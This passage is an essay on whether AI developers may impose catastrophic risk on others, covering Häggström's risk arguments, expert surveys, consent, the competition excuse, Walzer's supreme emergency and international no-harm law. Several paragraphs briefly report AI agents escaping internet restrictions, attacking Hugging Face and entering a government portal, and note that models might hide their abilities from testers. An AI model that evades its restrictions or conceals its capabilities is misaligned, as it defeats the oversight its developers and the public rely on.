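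Both tests apply even if nobody survives, because they depend only on what people could reasonably reject. The test done beforehand seems closer to the truth, but it counts the child's expected loss as the same 37 minutes of life whether the model endangers her alone or the whole world. Most people would think endangering the whole world far worse.

### The taxi and the bridge

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström does consider how many people are put at risk. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi ride with two close relatives. A bridge ahead has begun to lift, and the driver asks whether to jump it. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would say no. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, who was then about to decide whether to release GPT-5. The release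 would give millions of people a useful product, but it might also set free an AI that takes control from humans or kills them.

Häggström thinks three differences between the cases each give Altman more reason for restraint than the driver has. Nobody knows the probability of disaster from a new model, the stakes are vastly larger, and Altman, unlike the driver, doesn't ask the people he puts at risk. The lack of consent clearly counts against Altman. The size of the stakes is less decisive because, as Häggström acknowledges, the possible benefits are also much larger than the driver's five minutes.

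He also recalls that before the first nuclear test in 1945, three physicists studied whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. They thought it very unlikely but called further work "highly desirable" in their report, and the test went ahead. In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was probably not yet able to replicate itself and gather resources, and that more research was needed, but it released the model anyway. Neither decision led to disaster. These outcomes are some evidence about the dangers of bombs and of GPT-4, but they don't show that the people in charge knew enough when they went ahead.

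Häggström wouldn't object to a release with a 10⁻³⁰ chance of ending civilisation, because crossing the street probably has a higher one. Small acts can contribute to catastrophes, as when a chauffeur's wrong turn in Sarajevo helped to start the First World War. At a one-in-a-million chance, he multiplies by 8 billion people and gets 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses" for one product. Counting the 10¹⁶ people who might live on Earth in future would raise the expected toll to 10 billion, but he thinks this is unnecessary when people alive now are in danger. He doesn't treat the calculation as decisive, because philosophers disagree about whether to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous harms. Doing so can make almost any action look forbidden if someone can imagine a large enough disaster.

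### Two per cent, many times

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed in 2023 that each person has a "Faust parameter", the highest probability of extinction they would accept in exchange for the benefits of advanced AI. He put his own at 2%, because other things also threaten to destroy humanity and AI might prevent them. Häggström won't give his own number, but he says it is far below the current risk, which he judges to be well into double digits.

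Aaronson's limit was for AI development as a whole. A developer that allowed itself 2% for each release would soon go far beyond it. If each of 35 releases has a 2% chance of causing extinction, the chance of surviving all of them is 0.98 multiplied by itself 35 times:

1 − 0.98³⁵ ≈ 0.51

So the chance of a catastrophe across all 35 releases is about 51%. Keeping that chance to 2% would require a risk of at most about 0.058%, or one in 1,700, per release.

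This calculation assumes that the risks of the releases are independent, which they probably aren't. If the danger depended entirely on one unknown fact about how developers train models, then either the first release would be fatal or all of them would be safe, and the total risk would stay at 2%. But each new model tends to be more capable than the last, so the risk per release may be rising, and the total could be well above 51%.

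Even if everyone agreed on a total limit, the calculation would leave open how to divide it fairly among OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Nobody has done so, and each company can say, perhaps truthfully, that its next model adds very little risk.

### What experts estimate

Several groups have asked experts how likely an AI catastrophe is, though they didn't all ask about the same catastrophe.

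| Who answered | What they estimated | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, with no deadline | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | The same | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Expert forecasting panel, May–June 2026 | An AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people, by 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
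| AI experts in a Delphi study, late 2025 | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or something comparable, by 2030, from dangerous AI capabilities | Mean 21.5% |

The 2023 answers varied widely, with the middle 90% running from 0 to 70%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026). AI Impacts ran that survey and the one in December 2024, whose results appeared only in September 2026. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania reports that a quarter of researchers in the later survey answered 1% or less and a quarter answered 25% or more, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

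The sample is another weakness. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts wrote to nearly 20,000 researchers for the later survey and that about 10% replied. People who worry about AI may be more likely to reply, but people who worry a great deal may never join the field. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) found that a self-selected audience at Harvard gave a mean answer of about 50% to a similar question, which shows how much the results can depend on who is asked.

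The answers also depend on how the question is worded. The researchers surveyed in 2024 gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but of being able to take over every occupation only by 2098. These dates are hard to reconcile. If small changes of wording can move a date by half a century, they can probably also move an estimate of extinction. In an FAQ, AI Impacts' lead researcher argues that people underrate the survey's methods because of misunderstandings. But even a perfect survey would show only what researchers believe, and knowing how to build a model doesn't make someone good at forecasting its effects.

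The panel for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* includes AI experts and people with a record of accurate predictions. Both groups thought a smaller disaster, causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, was more likely than not by 2050. The most alarming figures come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study, in which experts revise their answers after seeing each other's reasons. The experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of risk at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years. But the study's definition of catastrophe is loose enough to include a very expensive software failure. Saeri, Graham and colleagues also warn against adding the risks together, since the same disaster could count under several headings.

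Asking language models can't settle the matter either. Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 of them, and their answers clustered around 10%. He thinks they were probably repeating what people had written, including the surveys.

### What developers estimate

Developers' own assessments mostly measure what models can do rather than how likely they are to cause harm. Under the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which Häggström describes, the company tested models for dangerous abilities in cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and acting autonomously. It graded each from low to critical and took the highest grade as the model's overall risk level. Staff can use such a grade to decide when to add safeguards, but they can't check it against a probability limit like Aaronson's because the grade isn't a probability.

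Häggström also doubts that the tests can show a model is safe. Testers can't try every situation in which a model will be used. A capable model might also hide its abilities, and in its 2025 framework OpenAI listed this among the problems for which it was still developing tests. Staff also have to run the model before they know whether running it is dangerous, as Hugging Face learned in 2026.

Some of the people who build these models have given estimates of the risk, which are often high. Häggström cites a 2023 interview in which Dario Amodei put it at 10 to 25%. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50%, while Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. These are individuals' opinions about AI in general, not their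 employers' findings about a particular model.

A developer's own risk estimate still matters morally because it shows what he thought he was risking. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* compares Amodei to a head of McDonald's who announced a 25% chance that everyone who ate his burgers would die. The comparison is a little unfair, since Amodei's figure also covers other developers' models, and he may believe that his own company lowers the total. But someone who gives a figure like that can't claim he was unaware of the danger.

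The disagreement among experts has limited bearing on the duty, because even a low total risk would be hard to call negligible. Suppose the total is only 1%, spread evenly over a hundred releases. Each release then has a risk of roughly one in 10,000, a hundred times the level at which Häggström counted 8,000 expected deaths. The comparison is rough, because some of that risk is of disempowerment, which people might survive. But to call the risk negligible, a developer has to believe that most of the researchers surveyed are wrong by a very wide margin. Otherwise it has to argue that the benefits justify the risk, or that the people in danger have accepted it.

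### Consent

People can accept dangers that nobody else could rightly impose on them, as patients do when they give informed consent to an operation. Häggström considers extending informed consent to frontier models and runs into a problem that Hansson described in 2006. If everyone who might be harmed had a veto, a single refusal could stop any large project, whether a dam or a vaccine factory, so a rule requiring everyone's consent would forbid far too much. But without a veto, people who object can't opt out, so Hansson thinks it is wrong to speak of informed consent.

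Choosing to use a chatbot shows that people find it useful, but not that they accept the risk, since cancelling a subscription wouldn't reduce their risk. Developers might point out that very large numbers of people have made this choice, but it doesn't bind anyone else.

Häggström would settle for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it, but he thinks nothing like this exists. In 2016 Altman told the *New Yorker* that OpenAI was planning something more ambitious, a way for much of the world to elect representatives to a new governance board. A Truthdig article criticizes OpenAI for never doing this and calls the result tyranny. That word suits a government better than a company whose products people can refuse, although people can't opt out of the risk the company creates.

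An American election could settle whether to accept the risk for Americans, as it can for nuclear power stations, but not for Peruvians. An agreement among most of the world's governments would do better, though many of those governments never face a fair election. Walzer's presumption of fit is a reason to accept such a government's signature on a treaty, but it is much weaker evidence that the people are willing to accept the risk.

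### The statement on superintelligence

In October 2025 a large group of scientists and public figures asked for something close to this in a statement organised by the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, defines as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there was both "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and controllably and "strong public buy-in".

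According to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), the signatories also included Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatories soon afterwards. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed, said the statement wasn't a ban in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures. That describes the first condition well but leaves out the second, under which even a system that every scientist thought safe would have to wait until the public wanted it.

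The second condition, public support, makes sense if people have a claim to decide what happens to their society as well as a claim not to be killed. Häggström similarly says that even a successful transition would transform work and the rest of society, and that doing this without democratic consent looks unjust. But the statement doesn't specify whose support would count or how to measure it. It isn't clear, for example, whether the prohibition would end if the American public approved and the Indian public didn't.

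The institute released a poll of Americans along with the statement. In it, 64% said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and only 5% supported the current, unregulated approach. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll doesn't fully support that claim, since someone can dislike the lack of regulation and still want America to develop superintelligence first. It is fairly good evidence that developers lack public support in the United States, but it doesn't measure opinion elsewhere, and any poll by a campaigning organisation should be treated with some caution.

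AI researchers may also be shifting towards favouring slower development. In the December 2024 survey, 34% preferred faster progress and 34% preferred slower. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The questions differ, so the change in opinion may be smaller than it looks.

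### Whether the estimates are too speculative

A developer could answer that it needs nobody's permission because the danger is imaginary. In *AI and the falling sky*, the bioethicists Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) point out that forecasters lack the actuarial statistics for AI catastrophes that they have for asteroid strikes. They also worry that talk of extinction draws attention away from current harms, and that technology companies have a conflict of interest when they lead the debate. Geoffrey Hinton said in September 2026 that a 10% chance of extinction within a decade was not unreasonable, but even he added that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

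This is a good reason to distrust any precise figure, including Häggström's, but not to treat the risk as zero. Someone who finds an old pistol and doesn't know whether it is loaded can't give the odds, but he still shouldn't point it at his neighbour. Jecker and colleagues themselves think that ordinary safety methods can reduce the danger even when nobody can measure it.

Häggström would require developers to show convincingly, before they deploy a model, that the risk is small. The evidence required can vary with the danger. Otherwise the rule might stop every new technology, since nobody can prove that something will never go wrong. A company that makes kettles needs to show only that they won't catch fire, while a company whose own chief executive has spoken of a 10% chance of disaster should wait until it has much better evidence before it takes the next step.

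### Whether the benefits justify the risk

Developers can also say that the people they put at risk stand to benefit. That matters on almost every theory of risk, and it is why driving is permissible. But the benefits and the risks may not fall on the same people. The experts in the Delphi study judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable, and held developers and governments most responsible for reducing the risks. Saeri and colleagues call this a moral hazard, because those who could make the models safer have less to lose if they don't. Developers would die too if AI caused human extinction, so they have a strong reason to be careful. But they would collect most of the profits if all went well, so they may accept odds that the villager in Peru wouldn't.

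Some of the benefits may not require the risk. Supporters of the superintelligence statement want developers to build narrower tools for medicine and science instead. If such tools could find most of the same cures, the cures would do little to justify building something more dangerous. Nobody knows yet how much narrower tools can do, and a patient with an incurable cancer may not want to wait to find out.

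Aaronson replied that not building advanced AI is also dangerous, because a pandemic or a nuclear war might kill everyone first. The forecasting panel's answers give this only limited support. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert sees a 15% chance that a catastrophe kills over a tenth of humanity by 2100, and a 10% chance that AI causes one, which leaves about 5% for everything else. If progress is slow, the chance from AI is 2%, roughly 30% of the total, which again leaves about 5%. The comparison is rough because medians don't combine exactly, but the panel doesn't seem to expect rapid progress to remove much of the danger from other sources.

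The two dangers also differ morally. A developer that holds back may fail to cure a disease, but it doesn't give anyone the disease. If the duty not to harm is stricter than the duty to help, as most people think, a small chance of preventing a catastrophe can't justify taking an equal chance of causing one. Aaronson could answer that the difference matters less when everyone's life is at stake on both sides, and he may be right if AI would make people safer overall.

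His argument assumes, however, that a developer can choose between a world with advanced AI and a world without it. Developers often say they have no such choice, because a rival will build the dangerous model anyway.

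## Whether competition releases a firm or state from the duty

A developer that gives competition as its reason for continuing may be sincere. Suppose its chief executive thinks her next model could contribute to a catastrophe, and knows that a less careful company is building something similar. If she stops, her company loses a great deal and nobody is protected, because the other company goes on. A villager in Peru is no safer, and may be in more danger, because the company that tested its models most thoroughly has dropped out. If the rival is in a hostile country, the chief executive's compatriots may also face a government with better AI than their own government has.

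This argument combines three claims that are easily confused: that restraint makes no difference to the danger, that it increases the danger, and that duties to one's own people outweigh duties to outsiders. Each claim needs different evidence, and the first two can't both be true.

### What one developer adds

Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 8% if the careful developer and its rival both build their models, and 5% if only the rival does. (These numbers are invented, like the others in this example.) The villager would face a 5% risk even if the careful developer stopped, so that developer adds 3 percentage points. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, that is 240 million expected deaths in a population of 8 billion, and the rival's recklessness doesn't reduce that number.

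Restraint would make no difference only if the risk were 8% whether or not the careful developer built anything. That could be roughly true of some kinds of misuse. A terrorist who wants help with nerve gas needs only one model that will give it, so a second adds little risk. It is less plausible for accidents, because each extra model in training is another that could get out, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face.

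The claim also depends on the rival continuing at the same speed. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese models are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind without the advantages of following closely. Chinese developers can now train on the output of American models (distillation), buy older datasets cheaply and copy methods that have already worked. If American developers held back each new model for six months, Chinese developers would have six months' less progress to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on American computing power would reduce the American lead more, but probably not eliminate it.

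These estimates rest on little evidence. ChinaTalk also reports Anthropic's claim that new safeguards have cut the amount of data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%. If that lasts, Chinese developers will depend less on American progress, and an American slowdown will do less to slow them. But as long as the rival's progress depends partly on the leader's, the leader's restraint also reduces the risk from the rival. In the invented example, the 5% might fall to 4%, so the careful developer's decision would reduce the risk by 4 points instead of 3.

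Sometimes, if one developer stops, a rival may do all the same harm. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit imagines two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither made any difference to whether he died, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither did wrong. Parfit argues that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone. So two developers can't both escape blame by each saying the other would have caused the harm anyway. Still, if one stops and the other does all the damage, the victim gains nothing, which weakens the reason to stop but doesn't excuse those who carry on.

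### When a careful developer makes people safer

Suppose instead that the risk would be 10% if only the rival continued, perhaps because the rival would test less without the careful developer's example, or because hospitals would lose the careful developer's models, which help them defend themselves. The careful developer would then raise the risk by stopping.

| Invented case | Both build | Only the rival builds | Neither builds | If the careful developer stops alone |
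|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial replacement | 8% | 5% | 0% | Risk falls by 3 points |
| Complete replacement | 8% | 8% | 0% | No change |
| Careful developer restrains its rival | 8% | 10% | 0% | Risk rises by 2 points |

If the last row is true, restraint does make things worse. The villager's own risk is 2 points lower because the careful developer builds, so she could hardly complain beforehand that the developer was endangering her. The developer would be justified in building unless it could lower the risk as much in some safer way.

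Anthropic says something similar about itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the company set out to make AI across the industry less dangerous than it would have been without Anthropic, by publishing its safety methods and showing that careful companies can attract staff and customers. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. This approach could well work, though the evidence is his own account.

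Amodei also admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. The blogger thezvi objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic draws its competitors into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to be responsible. Anthropic's position is justified only if the extra care outweighs the extra speed, and nobody seems to have measured either.

Imagining a world without Anthropic may also be the wrong way to judge a particular decision. A developer might make people safer by existing, publishing research and selling its current models, but still make them less safe by training a larger one. Amodei says in a footnote that a company can influence others to some extent without leading the field. If so, the need for influence is a weaker reason to stay in front.

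The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar choice in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George, a chemist who needs work, objects to a job in a chemical weapons laboratory but learns that a more zealous man will take it if he refuses. Williams thought that George's convictions should count as well as the results. They may give George a good reason to refuse, but refusing doesn't protect the people the weapons could harm. Those people would presumably want him to take the job if he would slow the work down and keep it slow. A developer has more trouble keeping its work slow, because its investors and customers reward it for speeding up.

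Two developers could both be right that stopping alone would raise the risk. If each keeps the other careful, the risk might be 10% if only one continues and 8% if both do. Neither should then stop alone, but stopping together would remove the whole 8%.

Competition is a much weaker defence when it only costs a company money. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* describes how pressure to catch up with Airbus led Boeing to hide the limitations of its 737 Max. Two of the planes crashed, killing 346 people. Competition from Airbus does not weaken the victims' families' complaint against Boeing.

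### Supreme emergency

A government can also argue that it owes more to its own citizens than to foreigners. Pogge would answer that this doesn't entitle it to harm foreigners. Walzer's rules of war likewise forbid deliberately killing foreign civilians, even to win sooner. But chapter 16 of his *Just and Unjust Wars* allows an exception in a "supreme emergency", Winston Churchill's phrase for Britain's position in 1939.

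Walzer argues that a government may override the rights of innocent people to save its own political community in a supreme emergency, when the danger is both imminent and of an extraordinary kind. Imminent defeat isn't enough unless it threatens something like Nazi rule, under which whole peoples faced enslavement or massacre. He thinks Britain may have met both conditions when it decided to bomb German cities in late 1940, because it was fighting almost alone and had no other way to strike at Germany. By the summer of 1942 it had Soviet and American allies and the emergency had passed, but most of the German civilians killed by the bombing died after that. He denies that the United States faced a supreme emergency when it bombed Hiroshima, since Japan's aggression was of a more ordinary kind and the Americans could have settled for less than unconditional surrender.

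If losing an AI race meant only that Chinese companies sold more software, the loss would be nowhere near grave enough to release a firm or state from the duty. It would be grave enough if a hostile state could use AI to destroy or subjugate other countries. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) say it is "not at all clear" that any state could gain such an advantage, partly because that state would have to reduce the damage from retaliation to a bearable level.

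The danger doesn't look imminent either. American developers are still ahead, though rarely by more than six to twelve months, according to Amodei in ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Defenders of racing might reasonably answer that AI could advance so quickly that an imminent danger would leave no time to respond, and a standard designed for armies may need some adjustment. But without any requirement of imminence, every state could claim to be in a permanent emergency. China, being behind, could do so with at least as much reason as the United States, and the villager would then face a risk from both.

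Britain in 1940 also lacked alternatives that the United States has now. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, reports that Amodei wants tighter controls on chip exports, better protection against model theft and measures against distillation. A government that can protect its lead in these ways has less reason to do so by endangering outsiders.

Walzer's test may be too strict in one respect, because it concerns the deliberate killing of civilians, while a developer endangers people as a side effect, which a lesser threat might justify. But Walzer also holds that soldiers must try to reduce the harm they do to civilians as a side effect, even at some sacrifice to themselves. One of his examples comes from another arms race. The Allies feared that a heavy-water plant at Vemork, in occupied Norway, would help Germany build an atomic bomb. They sent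 commandos before bombers to spare Norwegian civilians, although dozens of soldiers died in the first attempt. If the duty to take precautions that require sacrifice held despite the fear of a Nazi atomic bomb, it surely holds despite the fear of a Chinese model.

Companies have even less claim to the exception than states do. Walzer thinks an individual may not attack innocent bystanders even to save his own life, and he admits that he can't fully explain why communities should be permitted more. Whatever the explanation, it concerns the survival of a common life, which developers don't have. An executive who says her company must beat China is therefore using an excuse that only her government could offer.

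### What developers did in 2026

Anthropic made a version of the replacement argument part of its rules in February 2026. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards its models need as they become more capable. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that version 3.0 dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Since leading American developers are usually only a few months apart, this condition could excuse the company most of the time.

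Developers nonetheless held back several times later in the year without waiting for their rivals. OpenAI recounts in *Path to Astra* (2026) that in August it paused for two weeks the training meant to prepare its latest models for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. In September, after an agent in training got past its internet restrictions, the company said it would pause all other work in which its most capable models used tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

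OpenAI's pauses followed its own accidents. On 30 November Anthropic said that it had delayed the initial training of its next model from November to January, that no incident had prompted the delay, and that it would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* reports that the delay helped staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in the company's internal systems. So restraint by one company made at least some difference. Anthropic's shares rose almost 16% that day, so the delay didn't frighten investors much, though one day's trading is weak evidence.

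The company also promised to wait 14 days before using an advanced new model to help build its successors. Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, and Global News attributes the difference to pressure from competition and investors. If safety requires 60 days, competition explains why Anthropic falls short, but the people it endangers still go without 46 days of protection.

In September, Amodei had asked for slower development across the industry. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that AI was advancing much faster because it was helping to build its successors, and that a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage. He thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed putting independent evaluators inside each company, having developers in democracies agree on limits, and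 seeking wider agreement with authoritarian governments. Admitting evaluators was the only step Anthropic committed to take on its own. OpenAI promised to do the same, but thezvi says neither company has given evaluators the full access it promised.

Other replies were mixed. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk supported Amodei but thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. President Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by the commentator Alberto, also quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which saw the proposal as a plan to hold China back and preserve American "monopolistic hegemony". That suspicion is understandable, since Amodei supports export controls.

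More than 1,200 employees of AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support an international effort to slow development deliberately. Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want America to Outsource Its Sovereignty* calls this "unilateral technological disarmament", because nobody could check whether China was complying. The difficulty of checking is a reason to doubt that an international effort would work, but the signatories did not propose that America stop alone.

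The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* objects instead that expensive rules would protect Anthropic from smaller competitors. They might, which is a good reason to have someone other than the leading developers write them. But this doesn't show that the danger is imaginary, or that a company that believes in the danger may ignore it.

### Whether the excuse creates a duty to seek agreement

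If a developer or government is right that it can't safely stop alone, its duty to stop depends on whether others will stop too, so it ought at least to ask them. Similarly, a farmer who says he would mend his half of a dam if his neighbour mended hers can't let the valley flood and then blame her if he never asked her to mend it.

Even Hobbes accepted something like this. He thought that people who keep their promises when nobody else does make themselves prey, but his first law of nature is to seek peace as far as there is hope of obtaining it, and to turn to war only when there is none. Anyone who uses his argument as an excuse should also accept the duty to seek peace.

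A sincere party would first say what it would give up if everyone else did the same. Amodei rejects a pause because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, because the benefits are great, and because he believes developers can build it safely. Only the first reason concerns rivals, so thezvi reasonably asks him whether he would want a pause that bound all the relevant parties. Someone who would refuse even that pause isn't really relying on competition, and needs to defend the safety and benefits of AI directly.

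OpenAI took a more definite step on 22 November, when Pachocki proposed that developers agree not to pass certain limits until they can better understand and monitor their models. The limits would depend partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower figure generally means a more capable model. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that he published OpenAI's own figures although they would help competitors, but it mentions no other developer that had agreed. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that a simple comparison of perplexity per token would make Anthropic look closer to the limit than it is. Models process text in small pieces called tokens, and Anthropic's models divide each word into more of them. Engineers can probably correct for that, but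 only if companies share enough information.

Leaders' statements about the race also affect the chance of agreement. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a mathematical model, by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, of a race between two parties. In one outcome, both would prefer to pause but each fears the other will cheat. In another, the party ahead pauses while the party behind speeds up to overtake it. The room for agreement shrinks most as the winner's expected advantage grows. If that's right, a president who says that whoever wins AI wins is helping to create the conditions he cites as a reason to race.

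The firm or state in the lead may have to do more than offer to talk, because its rivals have most to fear from its success. Patell and Guest propose that the United States show that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival, even if it could. They distinguish two ways to make such a promise believable. *Costly signals* are actions that harm a state's interests now, or would harm them if it broke its word. A public promise is one example, because a president who broke it might lose the trust of voters and allies. *Foreclosure guarantees* would make the feared attack difficult or impossible. The possible measures they list include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how a model should behave.

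Patell and Guest identify two obstacles to making such a promise credible. First, the gains from using an overwhelming advantage might be so large that a lost reputation would hardly matter, so an aggressive government could make the promise, wait until it had the advantage, and then break it. American voters might not even punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary. Second, intentions can change, since new people come to power and power changes people. They therefore think it would be hard to reassure a rival that was certain the United States would soon be able to destroy it. A less certain rival would need less reassurance, perhaps only enough to decide that a preventive war wasn't worth the risk.

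They defend this as a policy that serves American interests and don't claim that the United States owes it to anyone. It also concerns how a state uses AI, not whether its companies build it safely, so the United States could keep such a promise to China and still let a developer release a model that endangered Peru. But Patell and Guest note that frightened governments may develop AI more recklessly to keep up, so a promise that reassured China might make the villager a little safer too.

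## What international law and AI agreements already require

Patell and Guest want the United States to give a promise that it may have no duty to make, but international law already imposes some duties that don't depend on a promise. The most relevant is the no-harm rule, under which a state must take care that activities on its territory don't do significant harm to other states. The rule is part of customary law, which develops from what states generally do because they believe the law requires it, and which binds them without a treaty. It resembles the moral duty that Shue and Pogge defend, but lawyers have to establish it from cases and state practice.

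### From smelter fumes to pulp mills

The usual starting point favours the state that hosts the developer. In 1927, after the French steamer *Lotus* sank a Turkish ship and Turkey prosecuted a French officer, an international court held that restrictions on a state's independence cannot be presumed. In Völkerrechtsblog's *The “Responsibility to and for Progress” in International Law*, Martin Schwamborn finds the same principle in a 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, which he reads as leaving states free to develop and use even high-risk technologies unless international law restricts them. Under this principle, the United States doesn't need a rule that permits Americans to train frontier models, and a state that objects, such as Peru, has to find a rule that forbids it.

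The nuclear opinion gives states less freedom than this suggests. The judges thought using nuclear weapons would generally break the laws of war, and left open only cases where a state's survival was at stake. Schwamborn also accepts that states must consider the cross-border effects of their decisions, and his main example is a smelter.

In 1941 an arbitral tribunal held Canada responsible for damage caused by a privately owned smelter in Trail, British Columbia, whose sulphur dioxide had harmed crops and timber in Washington State. The tribunal ruled that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, so that fumes injure people or property in another state, if the injury is serious and the evidence for it is clear and convincing. It also limited how much sulphur the smelter could release from then on. It had the authority to do this because Canada and the United States had agreed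 in a treaty to let it decide. A similar order today could limit how a US developer trains its models, but the United States would first have to agree to let a tribunal issue it.

In October 1946 two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters near Corfu, and more than forty sailors died. Britain couldn't prove that Albania had laid the mines, but the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible because it must have known about them and gave no warning. In its 1949 judgment, the Court said that no state may knowingly let others use its territory for "acts contrary to the rights of other States". The Court inferred Albania's knowledge from evidence such as its close watch on the strait, and said that control of the coast alone was not enough to establish it. The Court also held that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty by sweeping the strait for mines without permission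 three weeks after the explosions.

If American officials had known in June 2026 that an OpenAI agent was inside an Australian government portal and had said nothing, the case would have closely resembled *Corfu Channel*. They probably didn't know, since OpenAI seems to have noticed only weeks later. But Coco and Dias (2024) argue in *‘Handle with Care’* that the principle applies to private actors whose conduct can't be attributed to a state, and that it also covers what a state should have known, so a government's failure to look would not protect it.

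*Pulp Mills* (2010) shows that the rule may not help a state that can't prove unlawful harm. Uruguay had authorised two foreign-owned mills on the river it shares with Argentina. The Court repeated that a state must use all the means at its disposal to stop activities on its territory from causing significant damage to another state's environment. It added that general international law may now require an environmental impact assessment for industrial projects of this kind. Uruguay had broken a treaty by not informing the two countries' river commission in time. But Argentina couldn't prove that the one mill to open had polluted the river unlawfully, so the mill stayed open.

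### What due diligence demands

The Court's July 2025 opinion on climate change is now the fullest account of the rule. The opinion isn't binding, as Freshfields' *ICJ issues landmark advisory opinion on States' legal obligations* points out, but all fifteen judges supported it and other courts are likely to take it seriously.

The International Court of Justice found that the rule covers risks of significant harm from the combined acts of many states and private firms, even where each state's share is hard to identify. It rejected some governments' argument that the rule covers only direct harm across a border, like the fumes from Trail. The Court's view could matter a good deal for AI, where a developer may be right that its next model adds very little to the total danger. A coal plant's owner can say the same about the plant's emissions, but the Court didn't think this released the owner's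 government from the duty.

Due diligence is the care that a state must take to meet the rule. According to the Court, a state needs suitable laws, officials who enforce them, and some way to monitor public and private operators. It has to look for evidence about the danger and use protective technology that is readily available. It should also assess risky projects beforehand, and sometimes notify and consult the states that might be harmed. For frontier models, this might mean requiring developers to isolate dangerous tests, watch agents while they run, and report a breakout quickly enough for officials to warn the country concerned.

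How much care a state must take depends on the case. Besson (2023), in *Due Diligence in International Law*, lists the relevant factors as knowledge of the danger, capacity to act, control over the source, the probability and severity of the harm, and the vulnerability of those the duty protects. The United States would face a demanding standard on most of these because it is rich, has skilled officials and hosts several of the leading developers. Peru would face a lower standard if somebody trained a frontier model in Lima, though the Court would still require even a poor state to do something.

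This duty falls on the United States, which meets it by regulating OpenAI, and does not bind OpenAI directly. Clifford Chance's *The ICJ clarifies the legal duty of States to safeguard the climate* (2025) notes that a state that regulates private actors inadequately may breach its own obligations. The breach would be the government's own failure to supervise, so nobody would have to show that OpenAI was acting on its behalf. The United States could therefore break international law because its laws were too weak, even if the developer obeyed all of them.

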